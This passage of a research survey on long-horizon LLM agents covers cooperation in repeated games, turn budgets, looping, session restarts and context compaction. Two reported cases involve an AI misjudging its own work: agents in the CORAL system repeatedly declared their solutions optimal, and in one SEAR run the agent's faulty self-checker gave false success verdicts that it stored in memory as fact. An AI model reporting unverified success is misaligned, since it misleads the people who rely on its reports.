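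The control doesn't rule out an effect of length, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it does. The models cooperated more with the invented history than with two real rounds alone, but 78 friendly rounds are strong evidence that the partner can be trusted, and that evidence could easily outweigh a moderate harm from length. Eighty rounds of results are also probably only a few thousand tokens, far below the lengths at which padding hurt the tool-using agents.

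A second control compared two invented histories of the same length in the Traveler's Dilemma. One showed only cooperation, and the other mixed full cooperation with full defection in proportions based on real play. With two real rounds added to each, gpt-oss-20b cooperated 41.8% of the time after the cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one, but the two Llama models almost always cooperated after either.

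Distrust lowered payoffs, though distrusting a partner who has often defected isn't obviously a mistake. Gemma's average payoff in the Trust Game fell from 8.59 with 2 visible rounds to 5.19 with 80. When one player saw 2 rounds and the other saw 80, the player that saw 80 cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less.

Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first and 100% of the time when it gave only its choice. This was the largest such gap in the study, and in many other cases the difference was small or absent. In the running-sum experiment, however, errors in the history did not affect models trained to think. A model that can recalculate has no use for a wrong total, but past betrayals are evidence of what a partner will do, so a model that reasons carefully has grounds to give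 them weight.

Fine-tuning could remove the decline without shortening the history. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about future payoffs in the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and to at least 95% in the three games it had not trained on. But about 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

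### Keeping a story consistent

The benchmark in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* uses 100 interactive stories, drawn from film synopses, to test whether an agent can stay consistent with a growing set of facts. The model under test narrates, a second model plays a character, and a third keeps a list of established facts and checks each reply against it. The narrator must also keep certain commitments, such as having an alliance form before a betrayal. A run ends when the narrator contradicts a fact, breaks a commitment or ignores what that character just did.

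Narrators most often failed by contradicting facts. This happened in 40% of runs by GPT-5.2, the best narrator, and in up to 68% of runs by other models. For example, the list of facts may place a character on a bridge, and the narrator then describes them standing in a doorway.

These results do not show that narrators get worse as the story grows. 42% of GPT-5.2's runs survived 20 turns, which is what a constant risk of about 4% per turn would produce. But at that constant risk, the average run would last about 23 turns, and GPT-5.2's runs averaged 33. The risk therefore seems to have fallen later on, perhaps because the harder stories had already ended.

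The player's behaviour mattered a lot. By default, the player tries to break the story, for instance by claiming to have already taken a key that is locked in a room. With a cooperative player instead, GPT-4o-mini's average run lengthened from 22 turns to 46. The share of runs with broken commitments fell from 26% to 9%, but the share with contradicted facts fell only from 60% to 56%. Since these runs were about twice as long, the risk of a contradiction per turn was clearly lower.

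HiAgent, a memory system that condenses earlier events, reduced GPT-4o-mini's broken commitments from 26% to 4% of runs but increased replies that ignored the player's action from 13% to 38%. The condensed history may have kept the plot but lost the details of what the player was doing.

### What length and content each explain

Having more steps can also lower success, even if the longer prompt does no harm. Mittal tried to separate the two effects by presenting the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history and a summary of the current state, or all in a single prompt. Each doubling in the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened history and 33% with the single prompt. The difference between 36% and 33% could be due to chance.

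Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that prompt length does not. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The shortened history may have left out information the models needed, and even the full history, with at most 32 operations, was short compared with a coding agent's.

Some of the harm comes from errors in the code an agent has already changed, which deleting old text from the prompt would not repair. Peng and colleagues cite results from ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software bugs arranged in chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix in correct code.

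Peng and colleagues propose a measure of how much decline is left to explain once ordinary compounding has been taken into account. Let $q_i$ be the agent's success rate on stage $i$ when it starts from a correct checkpoint. The horizon residual compares the success these rates predict with the success of full runs:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln \frac{\prod_i q_i}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

An agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, the residual is about 1.41, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. Researchers cannot identify the cause from the residual alone. They would have to repeat the runs with one thing changed, such as a shortened history or corrected files, and work out a new prediction for each version.

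Length explains part of the decline, since adding irrelevant text lowers performance by itself. In models from 2025, the loss could be severe by 100,000 tokens, and the median coding step in *TraceLab* has a longer context than that. Length is much less likely to explain failures in short prompts, such as those in the repeated games. There, results differed by as much as 90 percentage points between histories of the same length but different content.

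In a coding run of 256 turns, the length and content of the history probably both affect the agent's decisions, as does any damage to the files. How much each contributes is unknown, because none of these studies varied them separately in runs that long. The controlled comparisons also used models that are now about a year old or older, and the large differences between models in *AgentLongBench* and the repeated games suggest that the contributions will differ in newer ones.

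## Stopping early, repeating actions and wasting extra turns

At every turn, an agent either acts again or ends the run, and training shapes how likely it is to do each. If nearly all of its training episodes ended by turn 5, it may stop around turn 5 on a task that needs 50, no matter how many turns it is allowed. An agent can also continue for too long, repeating itself or spoiling finished work.

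A larger budget can do little for an agent that stops early. Suppose the agent doesn't know its budget, and let $T$ be the turn at which it would stop if there were no limit. If a run that hits the limit counts as a failure, raising the budget from $B$ to $B'$ adds

$$\Pr(\text{success},\; B < T \le B') \;\le\; \Pr(T > B)$$

to the success rate. The gain can't exceed the share of runs that hit the old limit. If 3% of runs hit a limit of 32 turns, a limit of 256 adds at most 3 percentage points. An agent that can see its budget may pace itself differently, and then the bound no longer holds.

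Coding agents often leave most of their budget unused. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), nine combinations of agent and model had two hours for each task, but their sessions averaged between 7.7 and 18.0 minutes. The agents rarely measured their results and tried again. Stopping makes sense once a bug is fixed, but software can usually be made faster still.

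A higher turn limit helps when the old one was cutting off useful work. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised a coding agent's limit from 25 turns to 150 while keeping its context at 128,000 tokens. The paper reports more accurate patches, because the agent could explore more of the code and write more tests. Twenty-five turns is few for a coding task, so the old limit probably stopped many runs that were still making progress.

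### Search agents with budgets of 4 to 32 turns

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* trained agents based on Qwen3-8B with budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 search turns, then tested each agent at all four budgets. The agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

They repeated this for four training methods. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer. GiGPO also compares actions from different attempts in similar situations. IGPO rewards each search for raising the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and Tree-GRPO compares attempts that branch from a shared beginning. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers across five question sets.

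| Method | Train 4, test 4 | Train 4, test 32 | Train 32, test 4 | Train 32, test 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 22.1 | 43.3 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 44.9 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 44.7 | 42.4 | 44.3 |

Testing with more turns than in training made almost no difference. The paper reports a largest gain of 0.3 points, but its detailed results include one gain of 0.5, for Search-R1 trained at 8 turns and tested at 32.

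The agents barely used the extra turns. The IGPO agent trained with 4 turns made 3.00 searches on average at every test budget from 4 to 32. It seems to have learned to search three times and then answer. Search-R1's average stayed between 1.7 and 1.8 searches.

Training with a larger turn budget did not produce better agents either. Three of the four methods scored 4 to 6 points lower when trained and tested with a limit of 32 turns than with a limit of 4, which the paper attributes to unstable training. Chance differences between training runs may also explain part of the decline, since Search-R1 scored 37.9% when trained at 16 turns, worse than at 8 or 32.

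Search-R1 did learn to search more when trained with 32 turns, averaging 5.4 searches. It then depended on having them, and its score halved when the test allowed only 4. GiGPO averaged 1.4 searches after the same training and lost nothing under the tighter limit. (The averages of about 8 and 4 searches quoted earlier come from the paper's text. Its detailed results give 5.4 for Search-R1, 2.2 for IGPO, 1.4 for GiGPO and 2.5 for Tree-GRPO.)

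The researchers point out that 8 searches are almost always enough to answer these questions, so the agents had little reason to keep searching. They might benefit more from a larger budget on harder questions. The researchers also seem to have kept a cap of 4,096 tokens per response at every budget. If the cap included search results, it could have ended some runs well before they reached the turn limit.

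### More steps on problems that need exploration

The tasks in *UltraHorizon* require much more exploration, because the agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, it moves around a 10-by-10 grid on which five letters affect its score or energy. Landing on an A, for example, earns 2 points if the total number of steps is divisible by 3 and loses 1 point otherwise. In another, it enters pairs of letter sequences and infers five transformations from the output. In the third, it works in a laboratory, crossing alien organisms that have three copies of each gene. Only interactions with the environment count as steps, so the agent can take notes and run Python code without adding to the total.

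The benchmark compared fixed-length runs with runs in which the agent chose when to submit its answer. In the letter-sequence environment, all five models (all from 2025 or earlier) averaged 18 to 25 tool calls when they could choose, compared with 54 to 99 in the fixed-length runs. Qwen3-235B's score fell by 6.44 points, and the paper suggests that overconfidence or giving up too early may be the cause.

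Stopping early did not always lower scores. In the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 went from 71 tool calls to 12 and scored slightly higher. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could choose when to stop, it gained about 4 points in both the grid and the laboratory. It also made fewer tool calls, 72 instead of 79 in the grid and 33 instead of 69 in the laboratory. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that the fixed runs had been too short for Gemini.

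GLM-4.5 then explored with limits from 25 to 150 steps, and did 32 runs at each limit. In the grid, its score peaked at 7.30 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. A correct rule is worth 20 points, so the model found about one fewer rule across all 32 runs, which could easily be chance. In the letter-sequence environment, its score was poor at every limit and reached only 4.08 at 75 steps. In the laboratory, it did best with 25 steps and got worse with more.

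*UltraHorizon* attributes these results to information overload. Another possible cause is lost information, because the software kept only the 200 most recent messages. GLM-4.5 averaged 182 to 352 tool calls at the highest limits. If each call and its result count as two messages, the agent could no longer see much of its early evidence when it wrote its answer.

The proposed remedy, Context Refresh with Notes Recall, addresses both problems. When the history approaches the context limit, the software deletes everything except the standing instructions and tells the agent to reread its own notes. The paper reports that this scales better than just adding steps. In the grid, the agent made about as many tool calls as before (260, compared with 252) but wrote 39% fewer tokens. The method depends on the agent taking good notes, because it loses anything it didn't write down.

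Another experiment varied the number of hidden rules in the grid, with no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. The share of rules it identified fell from 34.4% with one rule to 5.6% with five. Most of this fall comes from dividing by a larger number of rules, because the agent identified about 0.28 rules per run whether there were two, three, four or five. The paper nevertheless treats the fall as evidence that long horizons are the main difficulty. The agent explored more with five rules than with two, making 88 tool calls instead of 70, but didn't identify more rules.

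### Continuing after the work is done

Agents that control household devices, cars and phones tend to stop too late. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026), which introduced SynthDCB, compared voluntary and forced stopping on 180 tasks with 259 goals. A typical goal is to cool a bedroom to 22 °C by 10 p.m. The simulation keeps running after the agent stops, so an agent that sets the air conditioner correctly at turn 6 can stop then, even though the room is still warm.

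Zhu and colleagues let the simulation continue after cutting a run off, and only then checked the result. The previously mentioned gap of 19.0 to 44.8 percentage points between forced and voluntary stopping at turn 10 therefore consists of goals the agents had already secured while they were still working.

Those extra turns may have been reasonable. The agent couldn't look ahead to the result as the researchers could, so it made sense to check the thermostat once more. The gap is best read as an upper limit on what a better stopping rule could save.

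Extending runs from 20 turns to 50 helped some models much more than others. The GPT models' gain of 0.13 points probably corresponds to one more success in 777 attempts (three at each of 259 goals). Gemini's gain of 14.7 points is about 38 of the 259 goals, so a common limit of 20 turns held it back much more than the others.

### Useful and harmful persistence

The length of training examples can affect an agent's persistence, as Dang and colleagues' terminal agents show. The four models described earlier were each trained on recordings cut off after the number of tokens stated in the table. The table shows how often each model succeeded in eight attempts at four of the tasks, with the average number of turns in brackets.

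| Task | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair an old Fortran build | 2 (10.5) | 3 (15.5) | 3 (11.6) | 7 (12.9) |
| Recover an archive's password | 0 | 0 | 4 (27.1) | 5 (32.6) |
| Write a scraper for a website | 2 (6.9) | 8 (7.4) | 3 (7.3) | 5 (9.3) |
| Complete a task in the Vim editor | 4 (28.3) | 5 (13.0) | 1 (18.8) | 3 (23.1) |

Persistence helps in the first two tasks. The Fortran build has to fail before the agent can repair it, so every success involves recovering from an error. The model trained on the shortest recordings often gave up too soon. In the web scraper task, it never recovered after seeing the bug. For instance, it judged the faulty output acceptable or edited a report instead of the corrupted data behind it. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) also links training on short episodes to stopping early.

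The last two tasks show how continuing can lead to failure. In some failed runs, the model trained on the longest recordings wrote a working scraper, noticed a small formatting problem and then broke the program trying to fix it. In others, it got stuck repeating the same correction. Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens gained 18 successes on some tasks and lost 19 on others, so the total hardly changed.

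Dang and colleagues describe this as a progression from too little persistence to too much, but the evidence that persistence becomes excessive is weak. The 12,000-token model did worse than the 16,000-token one on both the scraper and the Vim task, although it should have been less prone to excessive persistence. Some of the longest-trained model's scraper failures also came from stopping too early, after only a superficial check. With eight attempts per task, they treat differences of one or two successes as noise.

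### Repeating the same action

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied repetition more directly. They count a step as a repeat if the agent makes a tool call it has made before and gets the same result. With $a_t$ for the call, $o_t$ for the result and $\kappa$ for a function that removes differences in formatting,

$$s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \text{ for some } i < t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

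The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one repeat. In one run, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a map. It searched for an unvisited server but did not mark the result as visited, so the search returned the same server two more times.

This definition is easy to apply, but it treats one harmless double-check the same as twenty useless calls. It also misses an agent that keeps rewording a failing search. Longer runs are also more likely to contain a repeat.

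The untrained Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many small tool calls, when the prompt contained its full history. This rose to 57.3% when the software summarized the history at 4,096 tokens and 65.3% when it cut off older text at that length. Losing the record of an action is one clear cause. In 300 reconstructed histories, the model repeated its last call 3.3% of the time when the prompt still contained that call and 48.8% when it didn't.

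However, as the 29.0% shows, a complete record did not stop the looping. A filter that refused duplicate calls and returned the earlier result did not stop it either. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. The filter prevents the wasted call but doesn't help the agent decide what to do next.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained the policy on its own loops. For each repeated action $y^-$, they looked for the first later action $y^+$ in the same run that was different and not itself a repeat. Training then made $y^+$ more likely than $y^-$ given the history $x$ just before the repeat, by minimising

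$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi_\theta$ can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This method, direct preference optimization, needs no information about whether the run succeeded.

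After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 4.7% to 12.8% of runs, depending on how much history it was given. With summaries at 4,096 tokens, training shortened its average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while its success rate hardly changed (25.1% before training and 25.9% after).

Fewer repeats explain only part of that reduction in steps. Looping runs had contained 6.5 repeats on average, or 3.7 per run across all runs, but the trained agent took 10.3 fewer steps, so it must also have dropped many actions that were not repeats. The training seems to have changed when the agent stops as well as how often it repeats itself.

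It is less clear whether loops cause failure. Across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others, but a hard task can cause both. Training raised success by about 7 points for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which suggests that loops had caused some of their failures. But an agent that stops looping may still not know how to solve the task. In the text simulator ScienceWorld, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on loops from several environments looped less (83.5% of runs instead of 96.5%) but completed fewer tasks (1.5% instead of 3.5%).

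### One long session or several short ones

If an agent stalls, it may be better to start again than to give it more turns. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a fresh session solves a particular task by the time it has used an amount $t$ of the budget. One session with the whole budget $B$ succeeds with probability $F(B)$. If a reliable test can recognise a solution, $k$ independent sessions with equal shares of the budget succeed with probability

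$$1 - \bigl[1 - F(B/k)\bigr]^k.$$

One long session and several short ones with the same total budget are equally likely to succeed if solutions arrive at a constant rate, $F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Restarting works better if the early part of a session is more productive than the rest. Suppose a session solves the task in the first third of its budget 30% of the time and otherwise gets stuck for good. One long session then succeeds 30% of the time, while at least one of three short sessions succeeds 66% of the time. But if the agent needs half the budget to understand the problem, all three short sessions fail.

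*SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) made this comparison with coding agents that write programs to control simulated robots. An agent had either one long session or three fresh sessions, each a third as long. From the three short sessions, the researchers kept the program with the best validation score. In RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks, the long session lasted two hours and each short one lasted 40 minutes.

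| Model on RoboLab | Typical time to first success | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 minutes | Three short sessions, by 1.6 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36 minutes | Three short sessions, by 2.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | About an hour | One long session |
| Kimi K3 | Nearly an hour and a half | One long session |

The last three models scored between 5 and 24 points lower when their time was split into shorter sessions. Kimi K3 submitted a program in only 10% of its short sessions, compared with 68% of its long ones. The largest difference was on tasks with hidden hardware faults, where Opus 5 scored 66 points higher with a full hour than with three 20-minute sessions. Its first success typically took 28 minutes.

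Wang and colleagues conclude that whether short sessions or one long session works better depends on how the time to first success compares with the length of a short session. Making sessions too short lowered scores much more than making them too long. When short sessions were long enough, they scored only slightly higher than one long session, and averaged over all five groups of tasks, even GPT-5.6 Sol did 2.9 points better with one long session.

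Restarting looks better in runs far longer than two hours. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026), as summarized in *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), studied coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. That would be about 2,400 turns at the 41,000 tokens per turn of the long command-line runs described earlier. The agents at first improved faster than independent sampling, the reference for repeated fresh attempts, but fell below it as the sessions grew. Several shorter sessions could therefore achieve more than one long session with the same budget.

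A restart has to remove the conversation that led the agent to stop. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which CORAL, a system of parallel research agents, tried to speed up a program for graphics chips. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions contained no tool calls. CORAL restarted its agents, but each one resumed its old conversation, including the decision that nothing was left to do.

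An agent can start afresh and still keep its earlier work. In *ProgramGym* (2026), a fine-tuned model tried to reproduce the behaviour of existing programs in rounds of revision. It passed 43.5% of tests after one round, 54.1% after three and 56.3% after five, so most of the gain came by the third round. The same model passed 42.8% in one long session with Claude Code, but the two setups used different agent software, so the rounds may not explain all of the difference.

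Anything an agent keeps across restarts can also carry a mistake forward. In one *SEAR* experiment, Opus 5 had to judge its own success and wrote a checking program based on just 16 trials. The checker reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent also used it to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without a second try at grasping the object. The agent saved the checker's verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup but no such checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

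## Summarizing the history when it grows too long

Compaction replaces most of the history with a summary that the model writes. This keeps every prompt within a fixed size, but the agent depends on the summary for nearly all its information about earlier turns.

### From trigger to continuation

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The software measures the history after each turn. Compaction starts when the space left in the context budget, $C - |h_t|$, falls below a threshold (10,240 tokens in their experiments).
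2. The software adds a request for a summary to the prompt. It asks for the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps.
3. A new prompt replaces the old one. It contains the standing instructions, the summary and the last two turns word for word.
4. The agent continues from the new prompt until the threshold is reached again.

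The next compaction summarizes the old summary along with the newer turns. If $\Delta_k$ stands for the turns since the previous compaction, the $k$-th summary is

$$S_k = f(S_{k-1}, \Delta_k).$$

The fourth summary therefore depends on turn 10 only through the three summaries before it.

A long run can involve many compactions. In the README example, the context starts at 8,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per turn. If the budget is 64,000 tokens and each summary takes 2,000, the first compaction comes after turn 23 and another follows every 20 turns, for a total of twelve by turn 256.

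### How a detail disappears

In this invented example, a coding agent discovers at turn 9 that its test program shows old results unless run with the "no-cache" option. The table gives the part of each summary about testing.

| Summary | After turn | Text about testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Run tests with no-cache. Otherwise the program shows old results. |
| 2 | 43 | Tests run with no-cache: 14 of 20 pass. |
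| 3 | 63 | 17 of 20 tests pass (no-cache). Parser tests still fail. |
| 4 | 83 | 19 of 20 tests pass. One parser test still fails. |

The agent then fixes the last bug, runs the tests without the option, sees the old failure and starts to repair code that already works. Every summary was accurate, but the second omitted the reason for the option and the fourth omitted the option itself. No later summary can restore the option unless the agent rediscovers it.

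If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 66% chance of surviving four summaries and a 28% chance of surviving twelve. In practice the chance varies, because a detail the agent keeps using also appears in the newer turns.

A single incomplete summary can make a run fail. *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), published in 2026 as *Beyond the Context Window*, describes a model that compares the heights of 13 students two at a time to count the pairs in which the later student is taller. The model's summary gave the count so far, 28, but not which pair it had reached. It therefore resumed too far along the list, skipped 14 valid pairs and submitted 43 instead of 57. After training, the model wrote in its summary to continue from the pair (5, 7), and it got the right answer.

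Summaries can also introduce errors. In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, a search returned the article containing the answer to a research question. The untrained model's summary reported no direct matches and listed this kind of search as a dead end. The next summary repeated both statements almost word for word, and the agent ran out of room without answering.

Such errors don't always build up. *MaxIM* (2026) found that after 25 updates, about 98% of the claims in a summary were true for a model that had only received instructions and 97% to 98% for models trained by reinforcement learning, but 74.7% for one trained by imitation. This measure doesn't count omissions, so the fourth summary in the testing example would score 100%.

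### Truncation, hidden outputs and folding

Truncation deletes the oldest turns and keeps the recent ones unchanged. It needs no extra model call and can't introduce false statements, but the agent loses its early discoveries at once and may forget what it has already tried. In the *DeLoop* experiments, Qwen3-8B repeated itself even more often with truncation than with summaries.

Instead of summarizing, the software can hide old tool outputs by replacing each one with a short placeholder and leaving the agent's own actions in the prompt. This can save a lot of space, because tool outputs are often much longer than the actions that produced them. The prompt still shows, for example, that the agent opened a file at turn 12, so the agent can open it again if it needs the contents. Hiding works less well when the output can't be reproduced, such as an error message from a server that has since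 restarted.

Sun and colleagues' Context-Folding method, introduced earlier, lets the agent decide what to shorten. The agent opens a branch for a subtask, such as finding where a program defines its date format. It may search and read for a dozen turns there before closing the branch with a short result, such as the file name and line number. The software then removes the intermediate turns from the main history.

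Folding shortens the history when a subtask ends and the agent knows what it produced, whereas compaction can interrupt a subtask halfway. However, folding may discard a detail from the subtask that becomes important only later, and the main history still grows by one entry per subtask. Sun and colleagues report that folding matched or beat keeping the full history on research and coding tasks, while using an active context about a tenth as long.

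### Repeated compaction with a fixed model

Experiments that leave the agent's model unchanged measure the harm from compaction most clearly. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks from AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps. The same model wrote the summaries, using the compaction procedure from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. Information in the apps stays available, so an agent that forgets a contact's phone number can look it up again.

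Success fell as the context window shrank. Truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better at 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries did clearly better only at the smallest size, with 72.8% success against 42.2% for truncation. Both methods had lower success than full history at every size, and the loss was greater on tasks that took more steps.

The agent also became less consistent. Min and colleagues ran each task twice, and the share of tasks that the agent solved in exactly one run grew as the window shrank. Compaction had made the agent unreliable on some tasks that it previously solved consistently.

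To see why, they stopped runs at the same decision under different prompts and sampled the model's next action many times. They then measured how far the choice of app call differed from the choice with full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

| Prompt | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Old summary and the newer turns word for word | 0.149 |
| Updated summary that covers the newer turns | 0.233 |
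| Old summary without the newer turns | 0.289 |

By this measure, summarizing the newer turns preserved only about 40% of their effect on the next action. The model either lost information or made poor use of what remained, and the experiment can't show which.

Agents also had trouble recognising that they had finished. At the last decision of a run, with a 2,000-token window, the model ended the run in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% with full history and 77.2% with truncation. Truncation keeps the latest actions in full, which may make it easier for the model to see that nothing is left to do.

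Min and colleagues then compared the agent's actions with and without the latest compaction, running it both ways from the same state for up to five steps at each of 590 points. Compaction added an average of 0.108 failed actions at the first step, or about one for every nine compactions. From the second step on, it also led the agent to use more actions to look up things it had already seen.

In a follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this harm builds up evenly. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 three times on each of 90 AppWorld tasks. As the window shrank, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once.

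Part of that pattern follows from arithmetic. If the chance of success on a task falls from 95% to 80%, the chance of succeeding in all three attempts falls from 86% to 51%, while the chance of succeeding at least once stays above 99%. Still, the result shows that repeated attempts could solve most of the affected tasks.

The researchers next examined 197 individual compactions. They restored the environment to the moment of each one and continued the run nine times with the summary and nine times without it, with no further compaction in either case. The harm $H$ of a compaction is the success rate without the summary minus the success rate with it. They proved that these harms account for the whole loss:

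$$P_{\text{no compaction}} - P_{\text{compaction}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k H_k\Bigr],$$

where $P$ is the probability of success and the sum runs over all compactions in a run. If each of twelve compactions cost an average of two percentage points, the total loss would be 24 points.

Most compactions did little damage, and only 11 of the 197 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. In the 15 runs that had originally failed, 43 of 67 compactions did not change the success rate, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. Longer runs were much more common, with 151 compactions increasing the average number of remaining steps, though only 12 added more than five. With nine attempts per condition, some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

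Min and colleagues conclude that severe harm comes from a few bad compactions. This doesn't rule out information fading gradually over several summaries. In the testing example, the first three summaries would have scored as harmless, and the whole loss would have been attributed to the fourth because it removed the last trace of the option.

The tasks were also short. Without compaction, GPT-5.6 Luna needed an average of 12.1 steps and at most about 12,500 tokens of context on the AppWorld test tasks. The researchers had to use a window of 4,096 tokens to force two or three compactions per task. The results therefore show the effect of frequent compaction on short runs. A summary of sixty turns may lose more information than a summary of five, and a run of 256 turns may need many more summaries.

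### Better instructions for the summary

Both studies tried to fix the problem by rewriting only the instructions for the summary. In the earlier one, the researchers chose 12 compactions that had led to failed actions and generated three summaries for each. They ranked the summaries by how many failed or repeated actions followed. They then showed another copy of the model the best and worst summary for each compaction and had it write five new sets of instructions. They kept the set that gave the most consistent success on development tasks.

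The first changes the model proposed could be harmful. When a summary contained a wrong variable name, the model often added a rule saying that variables from earlier work were no longer available, which contradicted the agent's standing instructions. Showing those instructions to the model fixed the problem.

The follow-up compared the continuations with and without each summary to find which summaries lowered success or added steps. A model then diagnosed what went wrong and revised the relevant parts of the instructions.

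Both methods build on ACON, which Kang and colleagues published in 2026. As Min and colleagues describe it, ACON compares runs that succeeded with the full history to runs that failed with a compacted one, and a model uses the comparison to rewrite the compaction instructions. One version of the rewritten instructions requires a table of login details and retrieved values, a list of completed and pending actions with evidence, and a check before any irreversible action. When a run has several compactions, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the failure, and a run can also fail by chance.

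The table shows success on 168 AppWorld test tasks with a window of 4,096 tokens. The figure in brackets is the share of tasks solved in every run. MiniMax-M3 and Kimi-K2.7-Code had two runs each, and GPT-5.6 Luna had three.

| History | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.7% (77.4%) | 82.7% (73.8%) | 84.1% (78.6%) |
| Truncated | 63.7% (53.0%) | 58.3% (47.0%) | 53.2% (45.2%) |
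| Summary, OpenClaw's instructions | 71.4% (59.5%) | 46.1% (33.3%) | 78.6% (68.5%) |
| Summary, ACON's instructions | 62.5% (44.6%) | 40.2% (27.4%) | 81.2% (70.8%) |
| Summary, the study's revised instructions | 77.1% (67.3%) | 84.5% (79.2%) | 84.7% (79.8%) |

Summaries made with the revised instructions did better than the other shortened histories for all three models, and slightly better than full history for two. The Kimi result is the most striking because the researchers had developed those instructions with MiniMax-M3. Kimi did worse with OpenClaw's original instructions than with truncation, so a poorly matched summary can be worse than no summary.

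ACON's instructions hurt performance in the earlier study but improved it in the follow-up, where ACON started with the same instructions and practice tasks as the follow-up's own method. ACON's performance seems to depend on the setup as well as the idea behind it.

The revised instructions helped MiniMax-M3 least on the hardest tasks, where they raised success from 60.3% to 63.5%, still well below the 75.4% with full history. On easy and medium tasks, they added about 7 points. With truncation, success on the hard test tasks was only 33.3%, even though truncation had done well on the first 147 tasks.

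The total savings were also smaller than the reduction in prompt length. With revised summaries, GPT-5.6 Luna took 16.6 steps per AppWorld task, compared with 12.1 with full history, and used about as many tokens in total. It used 15% to 19% fewer tokens than with full history on office tasks and about 12% more on customer-service tasks.

### Training with summaries in the loop

An agent trained only on runs that fit in its context window first has to work from a summary of its history when a run is too long for the window. Reinforcement learning with this summarizing, called compaction, turned on gives the agent practice, but a bug in the compaction software can then distort the training.

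*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter agent for command-line work. In one training campaign, the requested summary length did not match the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The software used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limit.

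The fault was easy to miss because training still produced runs and rewards, and the extra turns could have meant that the agent was working more thoroughly. The team warns that penalising long runs would not have fixed the memory loss, and recommends checking what the agent still remembers after a compaction.

Lu and colleagues' method, SUPO, treats a summary as one more action to learn. Compaction splits each run into segments. Every segment starts with the original request $q$ and the previous summary $m_{i-1}$, and every segment but the last ends with a new summary. Training follows the gradient

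$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R \sum_{i}\sum_{t \in \text{segment } i} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid q, m_{i-1}, h_{i,t})\Bigr],$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $h_{i,t}$ is the history within the segment, and the actions $a_t$ include the summaries. In practice, SUPO replaces $R$ with the run's advantage over other attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. Every token in the run gets the same advantage, so a summary that led to a correct answer becomes more likely along with the searches around it.

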